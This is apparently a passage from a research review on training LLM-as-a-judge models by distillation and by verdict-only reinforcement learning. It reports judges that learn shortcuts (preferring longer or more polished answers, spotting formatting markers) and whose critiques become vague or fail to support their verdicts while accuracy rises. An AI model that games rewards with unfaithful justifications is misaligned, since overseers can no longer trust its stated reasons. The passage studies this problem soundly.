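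One test of the preset-answer idea compared the answers students gave immediately with the answers the same students gave after a rationale. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, when the plainly distilled student's immediate answer was wrong, its reasoned answer was also wrong 50.8% of the time. When the immediate answer was right, the reasoned answer was also right 69.7% of the time. These figures would add up to 100% if the two answers were unrelated, but they add up to 120.5%. For the student trained with CasCoD, a method meant to free the rationale from the preset answer, the sum was 134.8%, and it was higher than for plain distillation on all four benchmarks. The CasCoD student's immediate and reasoned answers were therefore more closely related. This relation doesn't prove that the immediate answer shaped the rationale, because students tend to get easy questions right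 both ways.

Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, used the same tasks and a similar setup. Their method, CoPeD, trains the student to answer from correct rationales and rewrite incorrect ones, and gives less weight to training examples whose rationale and answer seem poorly matched. To test consistency directly, the team asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 whether each rationale supported the student's answer.

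| Model | Simulatability in Dai and colleagues' tests (points) | Rationales that support the model's own answer in Xie and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (ChatGPT) | 38.7 | 86.8% |
| Plain distillation | 35.3 | 74.2% |
| SCOTT | 32.8 | Not reported |
| Step-by-step | 3.3 | Not reported |
| CasCoD | 36.2 | 77.4% |
| CoPeD | Not reported | 81.2% |

About 13% of the teacher's rationales failed to support its answer, compared with about 26% for the student trained by plain distillation. Copying therefore roughly doubled the rate of inconsistency, although the two graders gave different figures for the student. ChatGPT rated 80.5% of the student's rationales as supporting its answer, while GPT-4 rated only 67.9% that way.

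Step-by-step, in the fourth row, trains the student to produce rationales and answers as separate tasks, so the answer never has to follow from the rationale. Its rationales barely helped the simulator, yet its average accuracy on the four unfamiliar benchmarks was higher than plain distillation's. SCOTT scored below plain distillation, contrary to its original results. It was also much less accurate in this setting, so the method may not transfer well to a different student, teacher and set of tasks.

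These experiments all test question answering, and many of the questions have several options or depend on stored knowledge. A judge often chooses between only two verdicts, and features such as length and polish may be enough to predict the correct one. Judging could therefore offer more shortcuts than question answering, but these experiments cannot confirm that.

### A teacher that starts from the answer

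Both SCOTT's teacher and the GPT-4 model that wrote Prometheus's feedback had the correct answer. In *JPO*, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters how such a teacher presents its reasoning. They trained models to predict the outcome of Chinese criminal cases in four written steps: the key facts, the relevant law, the charge and the sentence. A larger model, with 72 billion parameters, wrote the training rationales from each case and the court's judgment.

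In early experiments, when the teacher explained the judgment without a required format, it tended to start from the outcome and reason backwards. Kang and colleagues then required it to work forward through the four steps. To measure the effect, they trained one 7-billion-parameter student on each kind of rationale and kept everything else the same. They then trained both students with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct predictions, complete reasoning and agreement between the steps.

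For the main test, collaborators with legal training took 500 cases and in each changed one fact that should have altered the outcome, such as the severity of an injury or the quantity of a drug. Kang and colleagues counted how often the model's cited law, charge or sentence moved in the direction the law required.

| Model | Predictions that changed as the law required |
|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 43% |
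| Forward rationales, fine-tuning only | 61% |
| Forward rationales, then reinforcement learning | 83% |
| Answer-first rationales, then reinforcement learning | 60% |

The model fully trained with answer-first rationales responded to the decisive facts no better than a model that had only been fine-tuned on forward rationales. The gap between 60% and 83% is far too large to be sampling error on 500 cases, although each figure seems to come from a single training run. Forward rationales also slightly improved the predicted sentences, which scored 0.422 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.404 for answer-first rationales, on a scale where 1 is an exact match.

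The experiment does not isolate the effect of imitation, because Kang and colleagues give no counterfactual result for the answer-first student before reinforcement learning. The test also changes the facts of the case and lets the model write new reasoning, so it shows whether the outcome responds to the right facts, which a model could manage without using its written steps. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the forward teacher's rationales may also be post-hoc, because that teacher still knew the judgment. Nevertheless, the result suggests that how a teacher explains a known answer can affect how a student decides, even after a further stage of training. For judges, this is a reason to worry about feedback written for a score fixed in advance.

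### What fine-tuned judges appear to have learned

Some evidence does come from judges. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, examined Prometheus, Auto-J, JudgeLM and PandaLM, an earlier judge trained on GPT-3.5's verdicts. They argue that fine-tuning turns a language model into a classifier for one task, meaning it sorts inputs into categories and does little else.

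They trained the same base model, Vicuna, in two ways on each judge's data. One version generated its judgment as text, and the other output only a category or a score. They also trained DeBERTa, an older and much smaller model that cannot write text of this kind.

| Test set | Measure | Vicuna, generating text | Vicuna, classifying | DeBERTa, classifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | Accuracy | 82.4% | 82.2% | 81.3% |
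| PandaLM | Accuracy | 72.4% | 70.9% | 72.3% |
| Auto-J | Agreement with people | 47.6% | 46.8% | 31.7% |
| Prometheus | Correlation with the intended scores | 0.826 | 0.846 | 0.835 |

Generating text made little difference to Vicuna's results on any of the four. The text-generating version's verdicts were also much closer to the two classifiers' verdicts than to GPT-4's. This is consistent with the idea that a student can learn to predict verdicts from the input alone, and with Li and colleagues' finding that Auto-J was no more accurate than a version that wrote no critiques. It doesn't prove that the critiques go unused, because a judge that relied on its critique could reach the same verdicts as a classifier that didn't write one. DeBERTa's poor result on Auto-J's pairs shows that the choice of model still matters.

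The judges' mistakes suggest that they had learned a shortcut, often choosing the more polished answer even when it was wrong. Some pairs in the LLMBar test set contain a correct answer and an incorrect one that looks better, for instance because it is longer or more fluent. On the four groups of such pairs, Auto-J chose correctly 21% to 47% of the time and Prometheus 17% to 33%, compared with 64% to 77% for GPT-4. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time, so Auto-J and Prometheus both did worse than chance. Prometheus scores each answer separately, so equal scores may account for some of its errors.

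Huang and colleagues also found that the criterion in the prompt had little effect on the judges' verdicts. When Auto-J checked answers for factual errors, its accuracy on one set of questions was 58.3% with a prompt written for that purpose and 59.6% with its usual general prompt. Prometheus showed the same pattern, although its developers had trained it on a thousand different rubrics. A critique may discuss the criterion it was given, but if the verdict is equally accurate without that criterion, it probably reflects a more general assessment.

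When Huang and colleagues told JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain before judging, both kept to the format they had learned and gave the verdict first. GPT-3.5 followed the instruction, and its accuracy rose by 2.7 points on one test set and 5.6 on another. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether explaining first would have helped the fine-tuned judges, since they never did so.

Training on critiques can also improve a student model's answers without teaching it to base them on the critiques. According to Xie and colleagues' summary, *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024) found that students improved significantly when rationales came after the answer in the training data, even if the rationales were incoherent or incomplete. Because the student writes its answer first, any benefit must come from the extra text's effect on its weights, as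 with JudgeLM's explanations. Prometheus reached higher correlations when it trained on feedback as well as scores, but the same effect could explain this, so the result does not show that Prometheus uses the feedback it writes.

Imitation can also teach the style of a critique without the knowledge behind it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's outputs. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general problem solving, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and more imitation data didn't help. In one example, an imitation model explains the difference between two machine-learning algorithms using the same structure as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and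 a summary, but its explanation is completely wrong.

Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a model on about 6,000 examples of one kind of factual question, its accuracy on them rose sharply and approached ChatGPT's. Judging answers in a fixed format is also fairly narrow, which may explain why distilled judges do well on tests that resemble their training data and poorly elsewhere. Writing a sound critique is broader, because the judge may have to check a date, a proof or a medical claim that its training examples never covered.

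During fine-tuning, a student judge learns to predict each verdict after reading the teacher's critique, which is usually better than any the student could write. In use, it reads its own critique instead. If its critiques sound like the teacher's but contain more false claims, a student that follows them closely may judge less accurately than one that ignores them.

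## How judges are trained by rewarding correct verdicts

In reinforcement learning, a judge trains on critiques it wrote itself, the same kind it will read when it is used. It writes several critiques of the same answers, each followed by a verdict, and a program checks whether each verdict is correct.

The approach comes from mathematics and coding. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with simple rules. One checked the final answer, and another checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek chose not to use a second neural network to score the reasoning, because it had seen models learn to exploit such scorers during long training runs.

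### Pairs with a known winner

A program can check a judge's verdict only if it has a reference label. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 22,000 labelled pairs of answers without asking people which answer was better. About 5,000 pairs came from MATH, a set of mathematics problems with known solutions. In these pairs, the worse answer was a language model's solution that reached the wrong result.

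The other 17,000 came from WildChat, a collection of real requests to chatbots, most of which have no answer key. A language model rewrote each request into a "noisy" variant and answered the variant. That answer served as the worse response to the original request. For the Tips slogan, the variant might ask for a catchy post about a relaxing game, and the answer might well be slogan B, which is too long and never names the product.

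This method takes few resources, but whether the labels are correct depends on how the request is rewritten. An answer to a slightly altered request can still be a good answer to the original. A judge may also learn mainly to notice when an answer strays from the request, which is only one way an answer can be bad.

### Sampling and rewards

J1's training batches contain each pair of answers in both orders. The prompt asks the judge to reason first, setting out its criteria, comparing the answers and writing a reference answer if that would help, and then to give its verdict, A or B. The judge writes five outputs for each order, which differ because it samples each token from its own probabilities.

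J1's correctness reward is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. Whitehouse and colleagues also tested a consistency reward, which is 1 only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders. Neither reward measures whether the critique supports the verdict. Judge 3 in the slogan example, which always picks the first answer, would earn the correctness reward in one order but never the consistency reward. A judge that always picks the shorter answer would earn both on this pair, whatever its critique claimed.

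The consistency reward made the 8-billion-parameter J1 less sensitive to the order of the answers. On PPE Correctness, a large set of answers to questions with checkable solutions, the share of verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped fell from 36.8% to 28.7%. The share of pairs that J1 judged correctly in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%, while its accuracy in a single order fell by less than a percentage point. However, J1's main results come from the version trained with the correctness reward alone.

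### From rewards to an update

J1 learns from these rewards through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each output with the others that the judge wrote for the same input. If a group has G outputs with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of output i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

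Suppose the judge writes four outputs for the Tips slogans, of which A is the better:

| Output | Critique and verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "A names Tips and keeps to 42 characters. B never names it and runs to 112. Verdict: A." | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | "A tells readers that the game is free, which B leaves out. Verdict: A." | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | "B paints a fuller picture, and its hashtag invites sharing. Verdict: B." | 0 | −1 |
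| 4 | "B omits the name and breaks the limit, but its tone is warmer. Verdict: B." | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5, and each reward differs from it by 0.5, so the population standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1 and −1. (Software that divides by G − 1 when it computes the standard deviation gives about ±0.87, which changes nothing in the comparison.)

GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage, so training reinforces output 2's false claim that the game is free as much as output 1's character count. Output 4 correctly identifies both of B's faults, but its verdict is wrong, so training makes those correct remarks less probable too. The verdict alone determines whether the whole critique becomes more or less probable, whereas in the earlier imitation example the verdict token contributed about 0.1% of the loss.

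GRPO also limits how far one update can go. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its old one. The token contributes

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits. If ε is 0.2, a token with a positive advantage earns no further credit once its probability has risen by 20%. A separate penalty, the KL term, discourages the judge from drifting far from the model it started as. Whitehouse and colleagues used this penalty for the 8-billion-parameter J1 but not for the 70-billion-parameter one.

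Now suppose that all four outputs choose A. Every reward is 1, which is also the mean, so the formula gives 0 divided by 0. Software usually adds a tiny number to the denominator, which makes the advantages zero. The judge then learns nothing from the rewards, even if one critique was based on a real character count and the other three contained made-up claims. The same happens when all four verdicts are wrong.

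Such groups become common as a judge improves. If it is right 90% of the time on a given pair, all five of its outputs will be right in about 59% of groups. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JURIST*, derive a general formula for this while describing a small judge of computer code. If p is the probability of a right verdict, the strength of GRPO's learning signal is

√(p × (1 − p))

If a correct verdict earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, the standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct verdict. It is 0.5 when p is 50%, 0.3 at 90%, about 0.1 at 99% and zero at 100%. Before training, the judge could already solve many easy problems on every attempt, so those problems taught it little.

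GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so rewards of +1 and −1 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. Yet when Whitehouse and colleagues added a negative reward for wrong verdicts, accuracy rose by 2.9 points on one test and fell by 6.3 on another, which has only 205 pairs. If they used the standard GRPO formula and nearly every output contained a readable verdict, these differences are mostly chance variation between training runs. Small gaps between judges may also be due to this variation.

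### How J1 compares with models that learned by imitation

Whitehouse and colleagues compared J1 with two kinds of trained model at the same sizes. The first is the R1-distilled Llama models, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Llama on 800,000 of R1's outputs. The second is EvalPlanner, a judge trained on the same 22,000 pairs as J1 but with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses better and worse outputs collected in advance.

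| Model | PPE Correctness | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench, right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no judge training | 54.7% | 69.5% | 54.0% | 32.3% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 58.4% | 73.7% | 69.3% | 30.5% |
| EvalPlanner 8B | 53.0% | 83.0% | 68.1% | 30.2% |
| J1 8B | 59.2% | 85.7% | 73.4% | 42.0% |
| Llama 70B, no judge training | 65.7% | 85.4% | 69.5% | 48.6% |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 71.1% | 86.9% | 80.8% | 46.0% |
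| EvalPlanner 70B | 70.2% | 93.8% | 82.1% | 56.6% |
| J1 70B | 72.9% | 93.3% | 82.7% | 60.0% |

J1 beat the R1-distilled models on every test. On JudgeBench, the larger J1 model led the larger distilled model by 14 points, or 49 of the 350 pairs, which is too many to be luck. J1's lead over the larger EvalPlanner was much smaller, and EvalPlanner did slightly better on RewardBench.

Neither rival is a distilled judge like Prometheus or Auto-J. The R1-distilled models were trained to imitate general reasoning, not critiques, so J1's advantage over them may come simply from being trained to judge. J1 can also be compared with distilled judges, but they differ from it in more ways, which makes any gap harder to explain. The larger Prometheus 2 model scored 74.5% on RewardBench, according to *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), well below the smaller J1 model's 85.7%. But Prometheus 2 started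 from an older base model and was trained on different data. All of these scores measure only the judges' verdicts, not their critiques.

### What the reward can and cannot teach

With x, c and v as before and l for the reference label, the probability that the judge reaches the right verdict after writing critique c is

Q(c) = P(v = l | x, c)

Averaged over many samples, the reward makes a critique more likely if its Q is above the average for critiques the judge writes for that input, and less likely if it is below.

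Suppose the judge writes one of two critiques of the slogans, each half the time. After counting characters it chooses A, the correct verdict, in 95% of cases, and after praising the tone it chooses A in 60%. The average is 77.5%, so counting is 17.5 points above average and praising the tone is 17.5 points below. Training will therefore shift the judge towards counting, even though no one labelled counting as the better critique. Imitation, by contrast, makes the teacher's critique more probable whatever verdict the student would have reached after reading it.

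Chen and colleagues argue formally that fine-tuning a judge only on good judgments gives it fewer chances to learn to avoid shortcuts. A robust feature, such as following the request, and a trivial one, such as being shorter, usually favour the same answer. For example, a model might produce 1,000 judgments, 800 good and 200 bad, where the two features favour different answers in 10% of the good cases and 40% of the bad ones, or 16% overall. If a developer keeps only the good judgments for fine-tuning, just 10% of the training cases help show which feature matters. Reinforcement learning also includes the bad cases, and the judge loses reward on them.

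The argument depends on disagreements being more common among bad judgments, which is plausible but not certain. It fits Auto-J's training data well, because Li and colleagues discarded the examples where GPT-4 and people chose differently.

Under the same formula for Q, the reward does not favour an accurate critique over a false one if both lead to the same verdict equally often. For example, if a judge chooses A 95% of the time after either an accurate character count or an invented claim about the price, the two critiques have the same Q. In a small group, one will receive more reward than the other by chance, but these differences will not consistently favour either critique.

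Two critiques can have equal Q because they persuade the judge equally well, or because the judge had settled on slogan A before writing either. The reward is the same in both cases, so it can't make a settled verdict start to depend on the critique. If judge 3 always picks the first answer, its five outputs will all be right when slogan A comes first and all wrong when slogan B does. All five outputs in each group would get the same correctness reward, so the judge would learn nothing from either group.

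Reinforcement learning can even weaken the link between a judge's critique and its verdict. Besides favouring some critiques over others, it makes the right verdict more probable after each critique the judge writes. The judge can reach that verdict by following a sound critique, but it gets more reward by ignoring a misleading one, as judge 4 did when it argued for B and chose A. Training therefore favours ignoring critiques when they are often wrong and the judge can identify the better answer without them.

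Shortcuts in the data make this more likely. Chen and colleagues found one in Skywork, a popular set of 80,000 training pairs. About 30% of the pairs came from a source in which the worse answers consistently contained a stray formatting marker that the better answers lacked. A judge that learned to look for the marker would have earned the full reward on those pairs, whatever it wrote in its critique. Chen and colleagues removed that source before training.

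*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) states this objection in general form in its title. It covers models that answer questions, so its argument applies to judges only by analogy.

The objection is weaker when the judge can't reach the verdict in one step, as with the slogans of 97 and 104 characters. A careful count then has a much higher Q than a comment on tone, so the reward can reinforce it. But GRPO can only reinforce what the judge already produces, so the judge must already write a careful count sometimes.

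### Starting from a teacher's traces

Many developers have the judge imitate a stronger model before reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues explain that weak models trained by reward alone often fail to find good criteria for judging conversations. Their judge, RM-R1, starts from Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and goes through both kinds of training.

The teachers were Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. Claude wrote reasoning traces for just under 9,000 pairs, but about 25% of the traces reached the wrong verdict. Chen and colleagues gave each failed trace to o3 along with the right answer, and o3 wrote a corrected version. Claude probably judged without seeing the label, since it was wrong so often, but o3 was explaining a verdict it had already been given, much like GPT-4 when it wrote feedback for Prometheus. The o3 traces also cover the harder pairs,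 where a student would most need to learn how to reach a verdict.

RM-R1 first learned a fixed procedure by imitation. It classifies each request as a reasoning task or a chat. For a reasoning task, it solves the problem itself, then compares the two answers with its solution. For a chat, it writes and justifies a weighted rubric, then applies it to the answers, quoting or summarizing them as evidence. Chen and colleagues then trained it with GRPO on 64,000 more pairs. The judge wrote seven outputs per pair, and each output received +1 for a right verdict or −1 for a wrong one.

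They then tested parts of the process separately, using the 32-billion-parameter model. RM-Bench tests whether style distracts a judge from small differences in content, and RMB covers 49 everyday scenarios.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Imitation of traces only | 89.0% | 76.3% | 72.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 90.8% | Not reported | Not reported |
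| Imitation, then reinforcement learning (RM-R1) | 91.4% | 79.1% | 73.0% |
| Fine-tuning on verdicts alone, no reasoning | 90.9% | 75.4% | 65.9% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not enough, but their evidence is thin. RM-R1 beats the version without imitation by 0.6 points on RewardBench, which has about 3,000 pairs, so the difference could be due to chance. Most of the gain came from ordinary chat, where accuracy rose by 3 points, or about 11 pairs. On reasoning tasks, the version without imitation did better, with 96.3% against 95.2%. Training stability is a better argument for the imitation stage. When Chen and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model by reward alone, its reward dropped sharply near the end, while the model that had first imitated the traces improved smoothly.

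The comparison between imitation alone and imitation followed by reinforcement learning is also uneven, because the model trained with both saw about eight times as many pairs. The model that learned only verdicts nearly matched RM-R1 on RewardBench but scored 7.1 points lower on RMB. Training a judge to reason before giving its verdict therefore seems to help on some kinds of task, though this doesn't show that RM-R1's verdicts follow from the reasons it writes.

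Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect of imitation with two lists of symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained by reward alone weighed relevance, coverage and clarity without checking accuracy, and preferred the longer list. RM-R1 gave accuracy the most weight, marked skin lesions and vision loss as atypical symptoms, and chose the other list. Chen and colleagues describe RM-R1 as faithfully following its rubric. The critique supports the verdict, but one chosen example can't show that the rubric produced it. The objection to vision loss is also doubtful, since the disease can damage eyesight.

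A judge can also inherit a teacher's reasoning from its base model. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) presents judges trained by reinforcement learning without any example traces of judging. But these judges started from Qwen models that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's reasoning, so they had learned to imitate how a stronger model reasons in general, though not how it judges. Some versions of RM-R1 start from the same models and skip the separate imitation stage.

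| Judge | Starting model | Reasoning it had copied | Pairs used in reinforcement learning | Outputs per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | Llama | No judging traces from a teacher | 22,000 | 5 |
| RM-R1 (main version) | Qwen2.5 | About 8,700 judging traces from Claude and o3 | 64,000 | 7 |
| RM-R1 (DeepSeek version) | R1-distilled Qwen | R1's general reasoning | About 72,000 | 7 |
| Reward Reasoning Models | R1-distilled Qwen | R1's general reasoning | Drawn from about 420,000 | 16 |

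The Reward Reasoning Models were compared with DirectJudge, a version trained on the same data and base models that gave its verdict without reasoning. At 32 billion parameters, the reasoning judge scored 98.3% on RewardBench's reasoning tasks, against 90.9% for DirectJudge. On difficult chats, DirectJudge scored higher, at 85.1% against 81.1%. This fits the idea that written reasoning matters most when the judge has to work something out. On the difficult chats, rewarding correct verdicts does less to make the judge rely on its written reasoning.

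An imitation stage makes it harder to attribute a judge's behavior to reinforcement learning. RM-R1's KL penalty also discourages the judge from moving away from the model that had just imitated Claude and o3. If that model had learned to write post-hoc critiques, the judge could keep writing them as long as they didn't make its verdicts worse. In Kang and colleagues' legal experiment, the effect of answer-first rationales seems to have persisted through reinforcement learning in this way. J1's behavior is easier to attribute to reinforcement learning because J1 had no teacher's critiques to copy.

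## What happens to critiques when only the verdict is rewarded

A verdict-only reward does not directly depend on the quality of a judge's critiques. Two groups have trained judges with such a reward and compared their critiques before and after training. In most of their tests, the critiques got worse while the verdicts became slightly more accurate.

### Different critiques, same reward

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, point out that a judge's average reward depends only on how often it gives the right verdict. With x for the question and answers, c for the critique, v for the verdict and l for the reference label:

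average reward = Σ_c P(c | x) × P(v = l | x, c) = P(v = l | x)

The sum covers every critique the judge might write, so the result does not depend on c. Two judges that are each right 90% of the time therefore get the same reward, even if one checks every claim and the other only praises the winner's tone.

In one example from Sun and colleagues, the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A gives 6.62 hours, which is right. Answer B divides by 3,600 where it should multiply, and gets about five minutes. The paper prints two critiques of this pair by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model chose A in both, so a reward based only on the verdict would give each critique a 1. One critique identifies B's conversion error, but the other calls B's five-minute result "factually correct" and prefers A mainly for its presentation.

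The equation shows that a judge can give accurate verdicts without sound critiques, but this doesn't mean its critiques will deteriorate. A judge usually starts training as a model that already writes fairly specific critiques, and it could keep writing them.

### Matching a judge's reasons to a person's

To find out, Wang and colleagues, mostly at Alibaba's Qwen team, needed a way to score reasons. Their paper, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, is the source of the Tips example. They took 1,000 answer pairs from HelpSteer3, a public collection in which human experts chose the better answer and explained why. The pairs cover general conversation, code, science and several languages. The team had GPT-5 split each explanation into separate, specific reasons, giving each pair three to seven reasons, 4.4 on average. For a second test set, three people annotated each of 350 pairs of creative writing,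 and the team kept the 207 on which the annotators agreed.

The judge lists its five most important reasons and then gives its verdict. A second model compares this list with the human one and scores each human reason from 0 to 1. A reason gets 0 if the judge missed it, contradicted it or mentioned it only vaguely. Each of the judge's reasons can count towards only one human reason, so a broad remark such as "B ignores the instructions" can't earn credit for several faults at once. The overall score, which the paper calls rationale consistency (RC), is

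RC = (1/N) × Σ_k (S_k / n_k)

Here N is the number of pairs, n_k is the number of human reasons for pair k, and S_k is the highest total score of any one-to-one matching.

Suppose a person gave three reasons for preferring slogan A over slogan B: B omits the product's name, B is over 100 characters, and B uses a hashtag. The judge writes that B never names the product, that B is wordy, and that A is catchier. The person's first reason might score 1, the second 0.25 and the third 0, so the pair scores 1.25 / 3, or about 0.42. The judge's remark about catchiness matches none of the person's reasons, but it doesn't lower the score. The best of 19 leading models scored only about 0.4 on the main test set.

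Despite its name, this score is calculated without the judge's verdict. It seems to depend little on which model does the matching. When Wang and colleagues replaced one grader with a stronger one, the scores of the models they tested barely changed.

### Fewer specifics and more praise

Wang and colleagues then trained judges on HelpSteer3 with GRPO, the method that compares several outputs for the same input. They ran the same training with two different rewards, one based only on the verdict and one that multiplied the verdict reward by a score for the judge's reasons. Under the second, an output with the wrong verdict received no reward, however good its reasons were.

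The score for reasons also depends on their order:

reasons score = Σ_k (P@k × I(k)) / n

I(k) is 1 if the judge's k-th reason matches a human one and 0 otherwise. P@k is the share of the judge's first k reasons that match, and n is the number of human reasons. If a judge's first and third reasons match two of the three human reasons, it scores (1 + 2/3) / 3, or 0.56. Moving the unmatched reason to the end of the list raises the score to (1 + 1) / 3, or 0.67.

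| | Before training | Verdict-only reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC, main test set | 0.2505 | 0.2108 | 0.3718 |
| RC, creative writing | 0.2385 | 0.1677 | 0.2526 |
| Reasons that cite specific evidence | 93.6% | 45.4% | 98.7% |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing it with the other | 17.76% | 61.97% | 0.05% |
| Reasons that concern only style | 3.81% | 26.24% | 2.99% |
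| Reasons that nobody could check against the answers | 2.31% | 21.17% | Near zero |

With the verdict-only reward, RC fell by about 16% on the main test set and by about 30% on creative writing, which the training data did not cover. Meanwhile, the judge's verdicts became more accurate almost as quickly as those of the judge with the combined reward. Many of its reasons now named a criterion without locating a fault ("the code has a logical error") or were as general as "Response B is more detailed".

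The combined reward serves as a control because the data and the algorithm were the same, so neither can explain the decline on its own. The control's rise to 0.3718 is less informative, because its training reward scored reasons in much the same way as the test. On creative writing, the control gained only 0.0141, which could be chance with 207 pairs.

Wang and colleagues think the judge stopped checking carefully because superficial cues earned almost as much reward. Another possible cause is that a mistake in a specific claim, such as miscounting a slogan's characters, can lead the judge to the wrong verdict, while a vague claim like "A is more detailed" is unlikely to change which answer it favours. If a judge's specific claims are often wrong, vague critiques will lead to the right verdict more often, and training will reinforce them. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these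 explanations.

The scoring method probably exaggerates the decline. GPT-5 had instructions to keep only problems and errors from the human explanations, so the reference lists consist almost entirely of faults, and praise can rarely match them. In one example, a user asked for a list of fighting moves for a game character, and the human reviewers noted that the weaker answer left out a section called "Unique Abilities". Before training, the judge wrote that one answer had this section and the other didn't, and it got credit. After verdict-only training, it wrote that the better answer included all the required sections, naming this one among them, and got no credit. The second critique is less informative, but the judge may have noticed the same omission.

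A switch from finding faults to naming strengths therefore explains part of the fall in RC, but not why so many more reasons were about style or impossible to check.

Another published example is weaker evidence of decline. It concerns an option for a programming tool that the human reviewers said does not exist. The verdict-only judge said the option was real, but so had the judge before training. The judge trained with the combined reward said the option exists but does something else, and the grader still credited it with finding the fault the reviewers had identified.

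Rewarding reasons also improved the verdicts on unfamiliar tests. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs, the 14-billion-parameter judge scored 79.1% with the combined reward and 70.0% with the verdict-only reward. A larger judge scored 82.0% and 75.7%, respectively. Better reasons may lead to better verdicts, but a simpler explanation is that the combined reward lets the judge learn more from the same data. When every output in a group has the right verdict, the verdict-only reward provides no training signal, whereas the combined reward still ranks the outputs by their reasons. This extra signal could improve the judge's verdicts even if they don't depend on the reasons it writes.

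### Rewarding the reasons alone

Wang and colleagues also trained a judge by rewarding only its reasons. Its critiques contradicted its verdicts in 7.8% of cases, compared with 0.9% under the combined reward. They give no figure for the verdict-only judge, so we can't tell whether its critiques became less consistent with its verdicts as well as less specific.

Adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them gave the worst result. In this version, reasons carried 80% of the weight:

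reward = 0.8 × reasons score + 0.2 × verdict score

Suppose one output has excellent reasons, scoring 0.9, but the wrong verdict, and another has mediocre reasons, scoring 0.4, but the right verdict. With the sum, the first earns 0.72 and the second only 0.52, but with the product they earn 0 and 0.4. The judge trained with the sum contradicted itself in 16.5% of cases, yet it averaged 85.5% accuracy on two benchmarks, slightly above the 84.6% of the judge trained with the product. A judge can therefore be accurate and give reasons that resemble a person's even when its verdicts don't always follow from those reasons.

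Something similar could happen in imitation. The supervised fine-tuning loss also adds a small term for the verdict to a large one for the critique. A student could learn the two separately, by writing the critique the teacher would write and predicting the verdict from the question and answers.

The analogy is loose, however. A judge rewarded only for its reasons gets no training signal about which verdict is right, whereas a fine-tuned student is trained on each verdict immediately after the teacher's critique. The critique and verdict usually agree, so a student that copies both accurately will also be consistent. The closest evidence on real students comes from question answering, where Xie and colleagues found that a distilled student's rationales supported its answers less often than the teacher's did.

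### Right verdicts, wrong reasons

A team from the Chinese company StepFun and two universities ran a similar comparison in *R-Align*. Their measure, spurious correctness, is the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose critiques miss the main reasons in a reference critique:

spurious correctness = correct verdicts with the wrong reasons / all correct verdicts

In their example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. The judge picks the right answer because its bulleted list is easy to scan, but the reason given in the reference critique is that the answer is kind. Google's Gemini 3 Pro applies the measure by identifying the deciding reasons in the reference critique and checking whether the judge's critique includes them. The result is either yes or no.

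The StepFun team trained two Qwen3 judges, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, using a verdict-only reward. As a control, they trained the same models with a reward that also required the critique to match the reference. They also tested three 32-billion-parameter judges that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives spurious correctness on three test sets, where lower is better.

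| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, before training | 45.8% | 24.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, verdict-only reward | 44.6% | 25.9% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, combined reward | 34.6% | 21.7% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3 14B, before training | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3 14B, verdict-only reward | 46.9% | 29.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3 14B, combined reward | 29.2% | 14.6% | 26.9% |
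| RRM-32B (a Reward Reasoning Model) | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |
| RM-R1 32B, DeepSeek version | 50.7% | 25.0% | 46.5% |
| RM-R1 32B, main version | 32.9% | 18.3% | 30.0% |

For the 14-billion-parameter judge, the verdict-only reward raised spurious correctness on all three sets. On HelpSteer3, its accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of all pairs where both its verdict and its reasons were right fell from 44.5% to 40.1%.

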